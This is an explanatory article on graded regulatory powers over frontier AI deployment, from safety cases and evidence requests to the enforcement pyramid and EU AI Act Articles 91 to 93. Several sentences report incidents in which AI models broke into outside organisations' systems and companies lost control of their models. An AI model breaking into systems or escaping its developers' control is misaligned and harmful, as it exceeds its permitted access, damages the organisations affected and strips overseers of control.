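# Graded regulatory powers over AI deployment: conditions, staged release, evidence requests, commitments and recall

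## The range of powers between approval and refusal

Graded regulatory powers are the measures a public authority can take when it wants neither to approve a product unconditionally nor to ban it. Agencies that regulate medicines, aircraft and chemicals have used them for decades. Governments are now acquiring these powers over artificial intelligence, mainly over the few very capable general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

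Suppose one of those companies finishes a model that much of its revenue will depend on. It sends the regulator a document arguing that the model is safe. The regulator's staff are not convinced, but they have not shown that the model is dangerous either. Approval would expose the public to any danger the company has failed to rule out. Refusal would cost the company a fortune and deprive its customers of a useful product, and the agency would have to defend the decision, probably in court, without being able to point to any harm. If the agency can only approve or refuse, it may well approve.

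The company's document is a *safety case*, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues define in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an imaginary model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence is test results and reports from outside experts who attacked the model. The scope covers access through an online interface with automated monitoring, and it expires once the model has improved by more than a set margin. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

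A safety case can have deeper problems than a missing test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and think that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the practice. AI safety cases tend to argue, once development is over, that testing found nothing alarming. Aircraft are approved after engineers have reduced the danger through decisions made over years, with flight tests as one step among many. Without that history, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion.

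A regulator can often choose its response by identifying which part of the case has failed. If the evidence is thin, it can ask for more. If the argument relies on a safeguard that does not work, it can order a better one. If the case is sound for a few hundred vetted customers but not for the whole public, limiting access to those customers is the natural response. The case itself points to refusal only when no change to the evidence, the safeguards or the scope would meet the objective.

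A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, lawmakers have used the amount of training computation as a stand-in. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10<sup>26</sup>. A *veto*, or refusal, is a decision that a model may not be deployed at all. A *graded power* here means anything between unconditional permission and permanent refusal. This includes a recall, since the company may repair the model and seek to deploy it again.

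### The powers in order of severity

| Power | Who must act | What the company loses | How easily the step reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for evidence | The company answers; the regulator reads | Staff time and some secrecy; sales too, if the product must wait | Easily, though the regulator keeps what it has learned |
| Condition or mandated mitigation | The company builds the safeguard; the regulator checks it | The cost of the safeguard and any function it removes | Easily: the regulator can loosen or lift it |
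| Staged availability | The company limits who gets the model, where, or how much of it | Revenue from everyone outside the limit | Easy to widen, hard to narrow again |
| Binding commitment | The company offers terms; the regulator gives them legal force | The freedom to change its mind | Only if the regulator releases the company or reopens the matter |
| Temporary suspension | The company switches off access until the regulator lifts the order | All income from the model for the duration | Legally easy, but customers may have left |
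| Withdrawal | The company stops further supply | Future sales | Possible, if the company can win its way back to the market |
| Recall | The company takes back or disables copies already in use | Future sales, plus the cost and embarrassment of retrieval | Hard, and the retrieval may fail |

This order of severity is approximate. A two-week suspension may cost a company less than a permanent condition that removes its best-selling function, and the severity of a binding commitment depends on its terms. The European Commission's published text of Article 93 of the EU AI Act lists restriction, withdrawal and recall in one line. Of these powers, AI companies have the most reason to take suspension seriously, because the US government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026.

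The difference between withdrawal and recall, the last two rows, depends on how the company delivers its model. If the model runs on the company's own servers, ending supply also disables it for existing users, so the two powers are nearly the same. They differ when users have downloaded the model's weights, the file of numbers that determines its behaviour. The company can stop offering the file, but it has no reliable way to delete the copies users already have.

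The table omits fines because they punish a breach without changing the model's deployment. They still matter because regulators use them to enforce the other powers. In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

In nearly every row, the company does the work and the regulator demands, checks or accepts it. Graded powers are therefore easy to announce, but they depend on the company's cooperation or on the regulator's ability to notice when cooperation stops.

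### Before release and after it

Under *approval regulation*, as *Certified Safe* (2024) defines it, a firm cannot market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has explicitly approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft designs this way, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for medicines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) adds the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a third model for regulating AI.

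Approval in such a system usually comes with conditions. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator would first authorise the training of a large model, then agree with the developer on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" that permitted deployment and set the legal conditions of use and the safeguards that had to stay in place.

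*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes controls that begin even earlier, with training, and tighten gradually. Companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually need permission to start. A government could stop at any of these stages. Buhl and colleagues likewise note that a regulator might at first collect safety cases without the power to restrict anything, and gain enforcement powers only if the evidence of serious risk grew.

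A regulator learns more about a product after its release but has less control over it. The classic American example is Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat. In 1937 its maker checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance but shipped 633 crates without testing for toxicity. The elixir contained diethylene glycol, a poison. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the 234 gallons that remained. More than 100 people had died by then. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before sale.

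So a regulator can do more with the same doubt before release than after. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who later held back thalidomide, said in recollections published by the FDA that withdrawing an approval was "quite a tedious procedure", so it made sense to resolve every problem first. But a regulator that acts only before release must judge a model without having seen the public use it. Staged availability partly solves this problem, because a limited release produces evidence of real use while most of the market still has no access.

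### The default rule

The second distinction is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under one default rule, the company may not sell until the regulator approves. Under the other, it may sell unless the regulator intervenes. Delay hurts the company only under the first rule.

Medicines are the standard example of a "no" default, in which a product cannot be sold until the regulator approves it. US drug regulation works this way today, but it did not when Kelsey joined the FDA in August 1960. The agency then had sixty days to object to an application. If it had no objection, or if its staff forgot the date, the drug "automatically became approved". Kelsey remembered getting a reminder on the fifty-ninth day after each application arrived, and understood that the agency had once let a deadline pass by mistake.

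That September, Kelsey received the application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, as an easy assignment for a newcomer. The chemist, the pharmacologist and Kelsey each found gaps in it, and many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. The reviewers could not show that the drug was harmful, but they could declare the application incomplete. According to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), a request for more information reset the sixty-day clock, and this happened several times. The manufacturer had hoped to sell the drug in time for Christmas 1960 but was still waiting in late 1961, when news of the birth defects came from Europe. FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* records that the drug never went on the American market. Requesting more information, the mildest power in the table, had the same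 effect as a veto only because each request kept the drug off the market.

In 2016 Congress changed what happens when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lacks the information to judge a new chemical. Under the old Toxic Substances Control Act, a company gave 90 days' notice before making a new chemical. If the EPA lacked the information it needed, it typically dropped the review and manufacture could begin, according to the Environmental Defense Fund (2016), a campaign group. Since June 2016 the EPA has had to reach a finding on every new chemical before manufacture starts. If it lacks information, it must issue an order that limits or prohibits the chemical.

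EPA has restricted a much larger share of new chemicals since June 2016. Its *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* list 40,151 notices for new chemicals since 1979, along with 1,729 negotiated orders, 1,557 rules on new uses issued after review, and 2,082 notices that companies withdrew when facing EPA action. If each order, rule or withdrawal concerned a different chemical, about 13 percent of the chemicals were affected. For the period from June 2016 to November 2025, EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* show 2,357 completed reviews. The agency cleared 790 chemicals without restrictions, a third of the total, and 1,055 with restrictions. Companies withdrew another 489.

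The default cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2016 law also changed the standard of review. A default rule determines who bears the burden of delay, but a "no" default does not make an agency's review strict. Under the same statute, the EPA cleared 267 chemicals without restrictions and 79 with them in 2019, compared with 27 without and 101 with them in 2025. EDF's *The damage done, Part 2* (2021) attributes the earlier leniency to policy changes by the agency's leadership in 2018, after which nearly three-quarters of new chemicals went through without any conditions.

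That burden can be considerable. Bloomberg Law's *New Chemicals Under New TSCA* reports that the share of notified chemicals that went into manufacture fell from roughly 50 percent under the old law to around 20 percent under the new one, though by 2018 the newer chemicals had had less time to reach manufacture. In November 2025 the EPA had 446 notices under review. It was waiting for the company to provide information in 86 of those cases and to sign an order in 58. Companies in that position have a strong reason to provide the information or sign the order.

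Most AI law allows deployment by default. In the EU, the *provider* of a frontier model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, must notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but it does not have to wait for approval. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reserves the formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough.

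The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays an October Euronews report that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. According to Euronews, the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

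On paper, this request works like Kelsey's letter, which asked for more information because the file was incomplete. But there is no review clock to reset, and the request itself takes nothing off the market, so the pressure to answer comes from fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million. Wilson Sonsini notes that a provider can incur a fine just by ignoring a request, answering it inaccurately or denying access to a model.

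### Use and effect

The value of graded powers depends partly on whether a regulator is more likely to use them than a veto. A threat is *credible* if the regulator would find it worth carrying out when a company defies it, and a threat to ban a commercially important model may not be. The EPA's record on chemicals suggests that this concern is real. The agency has imposed 1,055 restrictions since 2016, but it refused to let a chemical on to the market, at least until the company had produced more information, only 23 times. Ten of those refusals came in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck down nine of the ten.

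The EPA refuses applications far more often when the company has another route to approval. Companies that plan to make a chemical in small amounts, or with little release and exposure, can apply for an exemption from full review. The EPA has denied 370 of the 2,661 exemption applications it has completed since 2016, or 14 percent, compared with 1 percent refused in full review. The two groups of chemicals differ, so the comparison proves little by itself. But a company denied an exemption can still file for full review, which probably makes the denial easier to issue and to defend.

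The effect of these powers also depends on whether providers expect them to be used. On 11 September 2026 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Christoph (2026) had warned in May, in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, that providers would judge the AI Office by its early conduct, and that dialogues ending in vague assurances would lead them to conclude that it was reluctant to confront them.

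The other question is whether a graded power achieves enough when a regulator uses it. A measure may be easy to impose because it burdens the company little and changes little. Kelsey's requests were mild in form, yet they kept a dangerous drug from the public for more than a year. If a company's model stays on sale while it answers a request, the request may produce only better documentation. Both questions also involve the risk that an agency will settle on a comfortable intermediate step and never refuse anything, though it may instead escalate to refusal when the evidence demands it.

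## Why a smaller sanction can be a more believable threat, and when it is not

A company can ignore a threat, however severe, if it expects the regulator to back down. In a very simple model of that choice, the regulator uses a measure if

*q* × *H* × *e* > *C*

Here *q* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm it would do, and *e* is the share of that harm the measure would avert. *C* is the burden on the regulator from political trouble, litigation, and blame for the benefits that customers lose. The left side is the harm the regulator expects to prevent. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the model works.

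Suppose *H* is 100. Refusing a model averts all the harm, so *e* is 1, but it costs the regulator 30. A condition, such as a compulsory safeguard against misuse, averts 60 percent of the harm and costs the regulator 4. If *q* is 0.1, refusal prevents an expected harm of 10 at a cost of 30, a net loss of 20. The condition prevents an expected harm of 6 at a cost of 4, a net gain of 2. The company can therefore dismiss a threat of refusal but should expect the condition.

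| Chance the danger is real (*q*) | Net value of refusal to the regulator | Net value of the condition | What the regulator does if it can choose either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −25 | −1 | Nothing |
| 0.10 | −20 | +2 | Imposes the condition |
| 0.35 | +5 | +17 | Imposes the condition |
| 0.40 | +10 | +20 | Imposes the condition |
| 0.70 | +40 | +38 | Refuses |

The condition becomes worth using once *q* passes about 0.07. Refusal does so only above 0.3.

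### What the regulator learns from defiance

Suppose the company rejects the condition. The regulator must now refuse the model or drop the matter, and at a *q* of 0.1 it would drop the matter. But rejecting a cheap safeguard is evidence that the model is dangerous. Imagine 1,000 such companies, of which 100 have dangerous models. If 60 of the companies with dangerous models defy the regulator, along with 90 of the 900 with safe models, then 60 of the 150 defiant companies have dangerous models, and *q* for a defiant company rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Refusing the model now has a net payoff of +10, and a company that foresees this has good reason to accept the condition.

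The argument depends on why companies defy the condition. If companies with safe models reject it as often as those with unsafe ones, perhaps because they think it unlawful or ruinously expensive, *q* stays at 0.1 and the threat of refusal remains a bluff. A condition is a useful test only if an honest company would have little reason to fight it.

Defiance can also reduce *C*, because judges and politicians will probably find a refusal easier to accept after the company has turned down a reasonable offer. With *q* still at 0.1, the cost of refusal would have to fall from 30 to below 10 for refusal to have a positive net value, and goodwill alone is unlikely to reduce it that much. Smaller changes in both numbers would be enough. For example, refusal nets +5 if *q* rises to 0.2 and the cost falls to 15.

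The model treats each case in isolation, but a regulator might refuse an AI system, even when refusal is the worse choice in that case, to show other companies that it is serious. In the example, the effect on other companies would have to be worth more than 20 to justify refusal at a *q* of 0.1. Refusing can also weaken the threat. When the EPA lost in court over most of its 2024 refusals, chemical companies learned that they could fight a refusal and win.

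### When the condition displaces a refusal

The same arithmetic can work against the public. When *q* is 0.35, refusal nets +5, so a regulator with no other power would refuse. If it can also impose a condition, it will impose one instead, because the condition nets +17.

If everything in the 30 that the regulator loses by refusing is also a loss to society, such as medical research that the model would have sped up, the condition was the better choice. But suppose that society loses only 10, and the other 20 is the agency's own trouble with lawsuits and angry politicians. Refusal was then worth 25 to society and the condition only 17, so having the power to impose conditions led the regulator to make a worse decision.

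The condition replaces a refusal when *q* lies between 0.3 and 0.65. Below that range, the regulator would not have refused anyway, so the condition is a pure gain. Above it, the regulator refuses even with the condition available. Whether the extra power does more good than harm depends on where most cases fall. Replacing one refusal at a *q* of 0.35 leaves society worse off by 8, which cancels the benefit of four conditions imposed at a *q* of 0.1.

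It is hard to tell from an agency's record whether it chose the better tool nearly every time or avoided refusals to spare itself trouble. The EPA's many restrictions and few refusals are consistent with either explanation.

Abolishing conditions would be a poor remedy, since it would give up all the cases where *q* is below 0.3. Reducing the agency's loss from refusal would do more. If the agency lost 10 by refusing, the same as society does, it would prefer refusal to the condition at any *q* above 0.15. Making "no" the default probably helps, because an agency that withholds approval does not have to take a product away from existing customers.

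### The enforcement pyramid

The best-known account of how mild and severe powers work together is the enforcement pyramid. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, put persuasion at its broad base, where they expect most cases to end. If persuasion fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then seeks, in order, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and revocation. It moves up only when the company will not cooperate, and comes back down when the company does.

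They call this approach tit-for-tat, after a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first, retaliates against cheating, and forgives once the other player cooperates again. The political scientist John Scholz had applied the strategy to regulation in 1984.

Ayres and Braithwaite's explanation of why a single drastic sanction fails is, in effect, that *C* is too high. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will find that power politically unusable except after an extraordinary offence, so very strict laws can lead to weak regulation. They compare such an agency to a country with nuclear weapons and no conventional army. Gaps in the middle of the range also cause problems. If the law provides only two moderate penalties, minor breaches go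 unpunished because either penalty would seem excessive, while the worst breach may gain the offender more than the larger penalty takes away.

The intermediate steps also make stalling less attractive. Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin showed that a rational company may put off complying even when compliance is worthwhile, because negotiation postpones the expense and may win concessions. Under an enforcement pyramid, a company that holds out faces heavier penalties and more frequent inspections.

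Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the more severe an agency's final sanction, the more of its work it can do by persuasion, and that removing the top of the pyramid would weaken the base. They draw on a study of 96 Australian agencies that included a group called "benign big guns". These agencies could take over banks, halt production on oil rigs or keep a costly new drug off the market, but they hardly ever used these powers and rarely prosecuted anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data cannot show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency might leave its strongest power unused because every company obeys, or because it is afraid to use it.

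Milder measures can depend on a drastic sanction that would be an empty threat by itself, because the intermediate steps change the regulator's position. Each rejected offer makes the company look worse, which raises *q*, and makes a severe response easier to defend, which lowers *C*. *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance* (Parker, 2021) describes the second effect, in which a regulator that tries dialogue first can later use coercion without destroying people's moral commitment to the law.

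The most severe sanction must still be worth using once milder ones have failed. If refusal imposed a loss of 50 on the regulator in the example, refusing would leave it 10 worse off overall, even after defiance had raised *q* to 0.4. A company that worked this out could also reject the condition, because the regulator relies on the company to build the safeguard. Ayres and Braithwaite recognize this weakness and warn that an agency with awesome powers it rarely uses may lose in court, or give way politically, the first time it tries to use them.

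Another objection is that companies don't always act as a unit or purely on calculation. Ayres and Braithwaite agree, and think this makes the pyramid more useful. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements in places where inspectors never took anyone to court. An agency that begins with punishment may destroy this goodwill. Coal-mine safety directors sometimes privately asked an inspector to order a repair, because head office had called it too expensive but would pay if the inspector insisted. In such a company, a mild demand can succeed without much of a threat because it supports the employees who already wanted the change.

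Critics also worry about the bargaining itself. Parker reports that Steve Tombs and David Whyte think negotiated enforcement hides a real conflict between business and the public, and other commentators think it creates an opportunity for corruption. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer is to include public-interest groups in the negotiations. For frontier AI models, this would probably require companies to show outsiders test results they would rather keep secret.

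### Tests of the pyramid

Many regulators have adopted the pyramid, but researchers have seldom tested it. The best evidence comes from a survey in which 999 large businesses answered questions about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) in 2004 and 2005. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms perceived the agency's moves and countermoves during an investigation. They tested tit-for-tat and "restorative justice" versions of responsive regulation.

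The study found little sign that tit-for-tat happened in practice. Where it did, there was a little evidence that it improved firms' behaviour, but none that it improved their attitudes. The restorative version had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behaviour. These results are disappointing for the theory, although they are better evidence of how rarely the agency followed the pyramid than of what would happen if it did.

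The same survey's findings on the agency's reputation gave the theory more support. *The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen, 2011) grouped businesses by whether they saw the ACCC as threatening, unthreatening, or both strong and fair. Fear of the agency had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that thought it strong and fair did better in both behaviour and attitude, but they were a minority. Firms' resources and management style probably mattered more than their opinion of the regulator. The survey also cannot rule out that well-run firms simply get on better with regulators.

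Inspectors may find the pyramid hard to follow. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) used observation, interviews and a survey to examine how food inspectors chose between persuasion and coercion. Different inspectors treated similar cases differently, and they often could not use the style that suited the case. Businesses also tended to see inspectors as more coercive than they meant to be. If a company mistakes a friendly question for an attack, it may retaliate, and tit-for-tat can then produce a quarrel that neither side wanted.

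The usual reply is that inspectors need better preparation. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), part of Regulatory Frontlines' blog series on regulatory practice, recommends guidance documents and training, and warns of favouritism and uneven enforcement without them. An office that deals with a few AI companies may find consistency easier than a national food inspectorate, but it would still have to make its intentions clear.

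It is also doubtful that regulators should always start gently. *Responsive regulation (3)* (Regulatory Frontlines, 2020) describes energy-efficiency regulators who began strictly and relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply. This inverted pyramid may suit a regulator that knows little about a new product and could not repair the damage from an early mistake. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) makes the broader criticism that a regulator should respond to more than the firm's attitude, which matters for AI because a cooperative company can still have a dangerous model. The paper argues that the regulator should also consider how the firm understands its situation, how well the whole regime is performing, and whether any of this has changed.

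As of 2020, it was unknown whether responsive regulation outperforms the alternatives on average, or when it works best, according to an evidence synthesis by the Chair in Regulatory Practice at Victoria University of Wellington (introduced in Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice*, 2020). Braithwaite is more confident. His web page *responsive regulation* lists studies as evidence that it works, including a 2016 systematic review of what deters corporate crime. The ACCC survey could not directly test the claim about the top of the pyramid, because every firm faced the same agency with the same maximum powers.

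### Why larger fines do not solve the problem

Raising fines can solve this problem only up to a point, as Coffee explains in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). A fine deters a calculating company only if its amount, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, exceeds the gain from the offence. If an offence earns $1 million and the chance of conviction is 25 percent, the fine must be more than $4 million. If the chance is 8 percent, it must be more than $12.5 million. A company worth $10 million cannot pay that, so no fine can deter it, a problem Coffee calls the *deterrence trap*.

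A legal maximum on fines can create the same trap even when a frontier AI company could afford to pay more. Under the EU's cap of 3 percent of turnover, a large provider could still profit from a breach worth more than 0.75 percent of turnover if the AI Office detected only one breach in four.

Larger fines also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Coffee traces the cost from shareholders to lenders, then to workers who lose their jobs, and finally to customers who pay higher prices. Courts know this and hesitate to impose such fines. In the credibility model, this hesitation is part of *C*. Regulators have at least as much reason to hesitate before refusing a popular AI model.

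A threat that the board believes can still fail to change what happens in the division that builds the product. Coffee describes a middle manager who faces a 50 percent chance of dismissal for missing a profit target, and a 40 percent risk that the company will be caught if the manager breaks the law. The manager may break the law even though the company's owners would never accept that risk.

Powers over deployment avoid part of the trap. A condition that removes a dangerous but profitable function also removes the profit, so the regulator does not need an enormous fine to outweigh it. But the company could still break the condition in secret, so the chance of detection matters, just as it does for a fine.

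Even a believable maximum penalty can be the wrong one for a small breach. If a company loses its permission to sell for filing a report late, it has nothing to lose by also hiding a failed safety test. Under the theory of *marginal deterrence*, penalties should leave an offender with a reason not to do something worse. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, modelled people who choose how much of a harmful activity to carry out while the authorities monitor every level equally. They found that the expected penalty for less harmful acts should rise by less than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal.

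The case for graded sanctions depends on how the authorities look for offences. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) shows that graded sanctions steer people the law cannot fully deter towards less harmful acts, provided that each act is equally likely to be detected. If the authorities can direct their effort at particular acts, the best sanctions are equal. An AI regulator is probably in a mixed position, since a general audit may uncover many kinds of breach, but the regulator can also investigate one danger, such as help with biological weapons, much more intensively than the rest.

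The limited evidence available comes from ordinary crime. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* combined sentences for a representative sample of US prison inmates with 50 years of state data, and found that penalties rise with the severity of the offence. This shows that states grade their penalties roughly as the theory recommends. It is weaker evidence that offenders respond as the theory predicts, and it provides no direct evidence about companies.

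Marginal deterrence can also conflict with the pyramid. A regulator following marginal deterrence grades penalties by harm, while one following the pyramid raises them for repeated defiance. Under the pyramid, a company's third trivial breach might bring a heavier penalty than another company's first serious one. *Marginal Deterrence, Escalating Penalties and Enforcement Inconsistency* presents a model in which pursuing both aims can make enforcement inconsistent. A regulator could reduce the conflict by reserving its most severe powers for companies that are both defiant and dangerous.

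### When the regulator can always ask for more

Some measures cost the regulator so little that companies have little reason to doubt it will use them. A request for more evidence is the obvious example, because the company pays for the research. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) shows how this can lead a regulator to ask for too much evidence.

In the model, a company wants approval whether or not its product is good. It pays for research that gradually reveals the product's quality, and the regulator sees every result. The company stops the research and seeks approval when the regulator's confidence in the product reaches an upper limit, and gives up when confidence falls to a lower one. Who sets the upper limit depends on who can make a binding decision in advance.

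Suppose first that the company can apply only once, and the regulator must either approve or reject the application. The regulator approves once the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss. If a good product would bring a benefit of 10 and a bad one a loss of 30, the regulator must be 75 percent confident that the product is good. The company does just enough research to reach that threshold.

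If the regulator can ask for more information whenever it likes, it holds out for more than 75 percent, because it values the extra information and does not pay for it. The company sees that approval is harder to win and abandons research sooner. Some good products never reach the market because nobody finishes testing them.

The regulator can do better by committing in advance to a lower standard than it would otherwise demand. The company then does more research before giving up, and both sides are better off. Henry and Ottaviani compare these regimes to stages in the history of American drug regulation. Before 1938, companies could decide when to go to market. The 1938 law let the FDA ask for more evidence, and the 1962 amendments let it set standards in advance for every stage of testing.

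In the model, the regulator lowers its approval standard and accepts some additional risk in exchange for more evidence, but it never lowers the standard below the point at which approval is worthwhile. The best arrangement also depends on the cost of research. If research were free and delay harmless, a regulator that committed to a standard would never wrongly approve or wrongly reject a product. When research is expensive enough, society may do better if the company has the final say over when to stop testing.

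The results do not transfer neatly to AI. The model assumes that approval is irreversible, that the company hides nothing, and that it cannot sell until it has persuaded the regulator. Most AI law lets a company sell before then, so a further request will not make it give up and may give it a reason to answer slowly.

### Models of AI regulators

Economists and computer scientists have begun to model this problem for AI, but some still assume that the regulator will keep its commitments. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the regulator commits to a rule for dividing computing power, chosen to perform tolerably across 13 possible technologies. The paper measures each rule's regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best rule for a regulator that knew the true technology. This method can identify a good rule, but it doesn't show whether a government would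 stick to the rule once a powerful company or a foreign rival gave it reasons not to.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) addresses that question directly. In its model, an AI company decides how quickly to scale up a technology, and nobody can reverse the scaling. The company and the regulator both learn about the technology's dangers as it is used more widely and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others.

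Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a policy can unravel. The company may change its behaviour because it expects to influence the regulator's later decisions. The regulator may learn that the scenario it designed the policy for is impossible. Or the technology may spread so far that the regulator no longer wants to carry out its plan.

Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. At each moment, the cap is the scale the regulator would choose given what it knows. The company may go slower without penalty. They prove that, within the model's assumptions, this policy gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company knows and however much its interests differ from society's. When the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only such policy that the regulator never has reason to abandon.

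This is probably the strongest theoretical argument for a graded power over AI. A fixed threat may require the regulator to do something later that it no longer wants to do, while the adaptive cap always matches its current judgment. But the model assumes enforcement by making the penalty for exceeding the cap infinite. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator also cares only about social welfare, so the model leaves out the burden that lawsuits and political pressure place on the regulator itself. They therefore show that a regulator would not want to change its policy, but not that it would be able to enforce it.

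The cost of regulating is central to other models. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) models regulators and AI companies that gradually shift towards the strategies with the highest payoffs. As the cost of regulating rises, regulators end up not regulating. Raising the direct benefit to regulators has the opposite effect. The cost plays the same role as *C* in the simple model, but over many rounds. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) likewise rewards regulators for catching unsafe behaviour and lets them decide whether to enforce.

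A weak measure may even be worse than none. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the final product less safe. Well-chosen minimum standards for both can increase safety and leave both companies better off, because each can rely on the other to do its share. A regulator's willingness to use a small sanction therefore doesn't make that sanction a safe choice, because its *e* in the simple model may be negative.

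Researchers sometimes simulate AI regulators that lack the most severe sanctions. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the regulator can ask for voluntary pledges, publish a warning, require disclosure, order an audit, impose a financial penalty or open an emergency investigation, but it cannot refuse or withdraw a model. In one version, the regulator must wait three months between requests for pledges and ten months between penalties, so it can use the harsher tool less often.

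Many existing AI bodies have even less power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that five of the nine dedicated AI regulators it counted, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, had no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions had a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its findings.

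## The EU AI Act's sequence of powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office can act on its findings because the EU AI Act gives the European Commission three powers over providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, examine a model directly, and tell the provider to make the model safer or take it off the market. Christoph describes these powers as an escalating sequence. They took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties did.

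In the legal text, only some steps depend on an earlier one. Going by the wording alone, the Commission could ask for a recall before it had evaluated the model.

| Step | What must come first | What the Commission can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | A need to assess compliance | Documents and any further information needed for that purpose |
| Evaluation for compliance (Article 92) | Insufficient information from Article 91 requests | Access to the model |
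| Evaluation for systemic risk (Article 92) | A risk to investigate, typically after a warning from the scientific panel | Access to the model |
| Compliance measure (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Steps to meet Articles 53 and 54 |
| Mitigation measure (Article 93) | The same, plus an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk | Safeguards against that risk |
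| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Limited supply, no further supply, or retrieval |

### Requests for information

*Article 91* allows the European Commission to request the documents that providers must draw up under the Act. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to produce technical documentation, among other things. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to assess and reduce the dangers those models pose. The Commission can also request any other information it needs to judge compliance, so existing documents may not be enough.

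The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, set a deadline, and warn the company about fines for false or incomplete answers. Lawyers may reply on the company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for their mistakes.

Outside scientists can also prompt a request. By 1 June 2026 the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia and serve renewable 24-month terms, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Panel members who need information for their work can submit a reasoned request for the Commission to obtain it from a provider.

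The AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests information, seeks access to a model or asks for a measure. Unlike the informal technical compliance dialogues that the AI Office has held since 2025, a structured dialogue has legal consequences. For example, during one that precedes a measure, the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

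### Evaluations and access to the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the board that represents the member states. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation, one of which is that the information already gathered is not enough to judge compliance. A vague answer to an information request can therefore lead to an evaluation of the model itself.

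The other ground is the need to investigate a systemic risk "at Union level", and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act's leading example of such a need is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies had lost control of their models. A qualified alert could lead to an evaluation even if OpenAI and Anthropic had answered every question in full.

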